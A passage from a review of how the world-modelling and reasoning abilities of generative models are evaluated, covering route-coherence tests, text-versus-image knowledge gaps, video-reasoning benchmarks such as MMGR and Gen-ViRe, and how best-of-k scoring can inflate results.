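Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes. The model "allows" a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%. When two routes end in the same state, there are no real distinctions between them, so the pair scores 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both routes and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a taxi can reach a corner by going east and then north, or north and then east. If the model allows a left turn after only one of these routes, the pair scores 0.

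| Training routes | Valid next turn | Same place treated alike | Different places, precision | Different places, recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the last column, Vafa and colleagues gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced by another valid turn, chosen at random. Without these detours, at least 96% of each model's routes were valid.

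They also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Some streets ran in directions that contradicted their labels, and some needed flyovers to cross other streets. To check whether a few mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

Some of the low scores have a less damaging explanation. A model trained on shortest routes should give other valid routes a very low probability, which lowers its recall. Detours also put it in situations that its training routes didn't contain. But even a model that generates only shortest routes should continue in the same way from the same place, so the score of 0.10 still suggests inconsistency. The threshold makes this score strict. If one turn has a probability just above 1% after one route and just below 1% after the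 other, the result is a zero.

An inconsistent map doesn't always ruin a model's performance. The random-walk model treated equivalent routes alike only half the time, yet all its routes were valid when detours were occasional. When detours replaced three quarters of its turns, 74% of its routes were still valid.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in language models that answered questions. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about seating three people when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further statements after both sets only 21% of the time.

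The method needs a world with a limited number of states and known rules, so it doesn't apply directly to video. A tester could still borrow the idea by giving a generator two openings that end with a ball in the same place at the same speed. An earlier bounce off a wall shouldn't affect what can happen next.

### Correct in text but wrong in the picture

With a unified multimodal model, a tester can check the same piece of knowledge in text and in a picture. Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, did this with invented facts. They made up ten characters, each with a favourite fruit and a favourite flower, and trained the language part of each model on text questions about them. They kept a trained model only if it answered every text question about the character correctly, and then asked it to draw, for example, "Kaelorix's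 favorite fruit".

| Task | Blip3o | Qwen-Image | Janus-Pro | BAGEL | BAGEL with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the character or an attribute, given the name | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Draw the character, given the attributes | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

All the models had the facts, but they rarely drew them correctly. BAGEL's score on the first task rose from 0.10 to 0.63 when it wrote out its reasoning before drawing, so it could draw the right things once the text named them. Training on text could have damaged the models' ability to draw, but that can't be the main reason for BAGEL's errors.

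The second task is weaker evidence for a gap between text and pictures. If the training questions all went from the name to the attributes, the models may not have been able to go from the attributes to the name in text either. Language models often have this problem, and Niu and colleagues give it as the likely cause.

They also tested whether the models could work out what to draw. One prompt requests as many erasers as "3 - 2". Others define a chain of symbols, such as "A" for 1 and 1 for a cat, and request the animal that "A" represents. Without written reasoning, the four models averaged between 0.02 and 0.05 across these tasks. BAGEL's average rose from 0.03 to 0.51 when it reasoned in writing first.

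Failed reasoning may not be the only cause of the near-zero scores. The answers to the easiest sums range from 1 to 4, so a model that drew one to four erasers at random would get about a quarter right. The best model got 13%. The scoring rejects any image that contains a second type of object or a distorted object, and for the symbol tasks it also rejects any image that contains letters or numbers. A model that draws "3 - 2" next to a single eraser could therefore fail even though it drew the right number of erasers.

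Training reduced the gap. Niu and colleagues had BAGEL solve the problems with written reasoning, kept the images that BAGEL itself judged correct, and trained it to produce them without the reasoning. Its score without reasoning rose from 0.07 to 0.29 on one-step sums and, after training on progressively longer chains, from 0 to 0.64 on one-step symbol tasks. A wrong picture therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge or can't learn to use it when drawing.

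Later papers report that generation and understanding have not reliably helped each other when combined in one model. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) compared more than 30 models and found that unified models generally do worse on standard understanding tasks than the VLMs they are based on. *What Generation Knows* (October 2026) described persistent gaps between the two abilities and little transfer from generation to understanding.

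### The same problems for different kinds of model

*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gave ten tasks to a wider range of models. Its 1,853 test cases cover abstract puzzles, navigation and physical common sense. It tested three video generators on all ten tasks and five image generators on the puzzles and the navigation tasks. Two Gemini models solved the mazes, Sudokus and maths problems in text.

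The scoring is all or nothing. In a maze, the path has to reach the goal without crossing a wall, and the maze itself must not change. Programs check the mazes and Sudokus, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores navigation and physics. The table gives percentages for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Veo 3 | Sora 2 | Best image generator | Best Gemini model, in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 3.67 | 0.00 | 9.17 | 59.33 |
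| Sudoku | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.60 | 65.53 |
| Maths problems | 10.61 | 10.56 | 72.69 | 74.14 |
| Short-range navigation | 60.00 | 0.00 | 75.83 | not tested |
| Navigation in a 3D building | 22.50 | 0.00 | 85.00 | not tested |
| Physical interactions | 41.67 | 76.00 | not tested | not tested |
| Sports | 60.00 | 64.00 | not tested | not tested |

The text models did far better than the generators on mazes and Sudokus. Part of the difference may come from the answer format, because a generator can spoil a Sudoku by accidentally redrawing one of the given numbers. Answering visually doesn't always lower the score, though. In maths, the image generator Nano Banana Pro scored 72.69%, almost the same as the better Gemini model. Google built Nano Banana Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, so it may work out the answer in text before it draws, much as BAGEL did.

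MMGR has no text comparison for its two physics tasks, so it can't show whether models understand physical events better than they can generate them. The physics scores are also uncertain, since each task has only 25 prompts and the judge agreed with people on 65% of the verdicts checked for Veo 3.

Cai and colleagues conclude that image generators often navigate better than video generators, but the judge's errors make this doubtful. For Nano Banana Pro's 3D navigation, the judge agreed with people only 21.67% of the time. If that rate applies to the final verdicts on the whole task, people would have passed between 7% and 37% of the images, compared with the judge's 85%. For Veo 3, with 75.33% agreement, the same calculation gives 2% to 47%. The first range lies entirely within the second, so either model could be better.

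Gen-ViRe, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, also tests reasoning through generated video but gives partial credit. Its prompts cover six areas, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores each video from 0 to 1. Sora 2 had the highest average, 0.560. Hailuo 2.3, Wan 2.5 and Veo 3.1 scored between 0.486 and 0.493, and the two Seedance 1.0 models and Kling v1 scored between 0.198 and 0.301.

Scores in individual areas can differ widely from the average. Seedance 1.0 Pro scored only 0.164 on logic and algorithms but scored highest of the seven models on space and time (0.621), which includes driving, moving objects and getting around obstacles. A model can apparently be good at continuing everyday scenes and poor at puzzles. Sora 2's scores were more even, but in its videos a dog walked through a closed glass door and an object moved without anyone touching it.

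Some failures on Gen-ViRe begin with perception. In one geometry problem, the model has to connect point C to point D, which is already in the picture. Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 both added a new point D in the wrong place and drew the line to it. Liu and colleagues didn't give the problems to a VLM as questions, so their scores don't show how many failures came from misreading the starting image and how many from reasoning badly after reading it correctly.

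Single examples can also make a model look better than it is. In one Sudoku video, Sora 2 put a question mark in an empty cell and then moved numbers into place. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model was acquiring "a genuine algorithmic capability", but it scored zero on MMGR's 300 Sudokus.

### Perception tasks solved by generating video

Researchers can also test a video generator on perception. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tried Veo 3 on 62 tasks and measured its performance on seven of them in more detail. They gave it an image as the first frame and a written instruction, with no extra training.

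To test segmentation, which means outlining each object in a picture, Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo 3 to cover every object in a different flat colour while the background faded to green or white. They compared the coloured regions with outlines drawn by people, using intersection over union. Veo 3 scored 0.74 on 50 easy images with one to three large objects, about the same as the image generator Nano Banana (0.73) but below the specialised program SAM 2. Its score fell to 0.66 when the background was white instead of green. They suggest that Veo 3's training data may have included many green screens.

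Veo 3 detected edges by turning them into black outlines and fading out everything else. It scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised system. Some of the outlines marked as errors were real edges, such as leaves and tyre treads, that the annotators hadn't traced. In a counting task, it had to place all the animals from a picture in a row on a white background so that a program could count them, and it got up to 93% right.

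These tests use video to answer a question about the first frame, although they count as simulation tests by the definition used so far because the model produces video. Objects don't turn flat green in the real world, and there is only one correct final picture. A high score shows that the generator can locate objects, but not that it can predict what they will do next.

A language model rewrites the prompts before they reach Veo 3, as with some of the systems in WorldExam. Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudokus. But they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the image alone, so the video generator probably contributed to solving those.

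In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning. The model did well at locating fine details and keeping a scene coherent for a short time, but poorly at long causal chains, strict geometry and abstract logic. Guo and colleagues call such models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own and suggest combining them with dedicated reasoning models.

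### The best of several attempts or the average

Wiedemer and colleagues report that Veo 3 solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes at least once in ten attempts. This way of scoring probably explains much of the difference between that result and Veo 3's score of 3.67% on MMGR's mazes.

If a model solves a given scene with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

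$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If all the mazes are equally hard, a model needs a success rate of only 14% per attempt to solve 78% of them within ten attempts. If some are harder than others, the average rate must be higher. MMGR also uses different mazes and fails any video that alters the maze, which may explain the rest of the gap.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two generators. Suppose generator A has a 20% chance of success on every scene, while generator B always succeeds on 30 of 100 scenes and always fails on the other 70.

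| Score over ten attempts per scene | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 20% | 30% |
| Scenes with at least one success | 89% | 30% |
| Scenes with ten successes | almost 0% | 30% |

The average predicts what someone gets from a single video. The share of scenes with at least one success better indicates whether the model can produce the right outcome at all and how much further training might achieve. Wiedemer and colleagues use it this way and describe Veo 3's results as a lower bound on its abilities, since another prompt might work better. In their symmetry tests, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points on recognisable shapes and by 64 on random patterns.

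But someone has to find the successful attempt, and a user or a robot often lacks the answer key that a tester can use. Wiedemer and colleagues also give scores for the best frame of a video, because Veo 3 tends to keep animating a scene after finishing the task. Each video has 192 frames, so the best frame from ten videos is chosen from 1,920. They report scores for the last frame as well, which requires no selection.

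Allowing repeated attempts also raises the scores of models that guess. If a question has three possible answers, one random guess is right 33% of the time, but ten random guesses include the right answer 98% of the time. On visual analogies with the same 33% baseline, Veo 3 did worse than chance at reflections and rotations when it had one attempt. A best-of-ten score could hide this consistent error. A fair comparison between a video model and a VLM also requires giving both the same number of attempts, because ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time.

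### When generation seemed to be ahead

In 2023, researchers were more struck by models that generated well and understood badly. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested the idea that generative models can produce expert-level work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. With $g$ for performance at generation and $u$ for performance at understanding on a task $t$, the hypothesis is

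$$g(\text{human},t) = g(\text{model},t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human},t) - u(\text{model},t) > \epsilon$$

In words, a person who generates as well as the model should understand clearly better, by more than some margin $\epsilon$.

The researchers measured understanding by having models choose the right response from several options or answer questions about generated content. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at generating responses but did worse at choosing them. How well the models chose depended heavily on the wrong options. On one summarisation task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when their errors were subtle.

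The evidence for images was less direct because Midjourney generated the pictures, while separate models such as CLIP matched pictures to descriptions. The researchers also didn't have people draw, and assumed that the average person couldn't match Midjourney's quality. Generation was ahead of understanding only when each was compared with human performance. The matching models were less accurate than people, but they were more accurate at choosing pictures than Midjourney was at producing correct ones.

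Niu and colleagues compare a model's pictures with its own text answers, while the paradox is about how a model compares with a person, so their results don't contradict the paradox. The tasks also differ, because Midjourney's prompts described what to draw, whereas BAGEL's prompts required it to recall or calculate this.

More recent results don't fit the general claim that models understand less than people. GPT-6-Astra, for example, beat human volunteers on the difficult video questions that Song and colleagues selected.

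### What a disagreement can mean

Most disagreements between the two kinds of test have several possible explanations, and it usually takes another test to separate them.

| Disagreement | Possible explanations | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers correctly but generates the wrong scene | The question covers only part of the scene; the model doesn't use the answer when it generates; it can't draw the answer | Put the answer in the prompt and generate again |
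| The model generates the right scene but answers wrongly | The scene is common in the training data; the wrong options are subtle; a different model answers the questions | Use an unusual scene, simpler options and one model for both tests |
| A VLM solves a puzzle that a video generator fails | The VLM reasons better; text is an easier form for the answer; the generator loses all credit for a drawing error | Score the drawing and the solution separately |
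| Every step is valid but the steps don't fit together | The model has learned local patterns; the test requires behaviour that its training discouraged | Compare different routes to the same state, then add detours |
| One attempt in ten succeeds | The ability is unreliable; the success is a lucky guess | Compare the success rate with random guessing over the same number of attempts |
| A probe finds information that the videos don't reflect | The generator doesn't use the information; the probe detects a trace left by the simulator | Change the relevant activations and check the video; try the probe on real footage |
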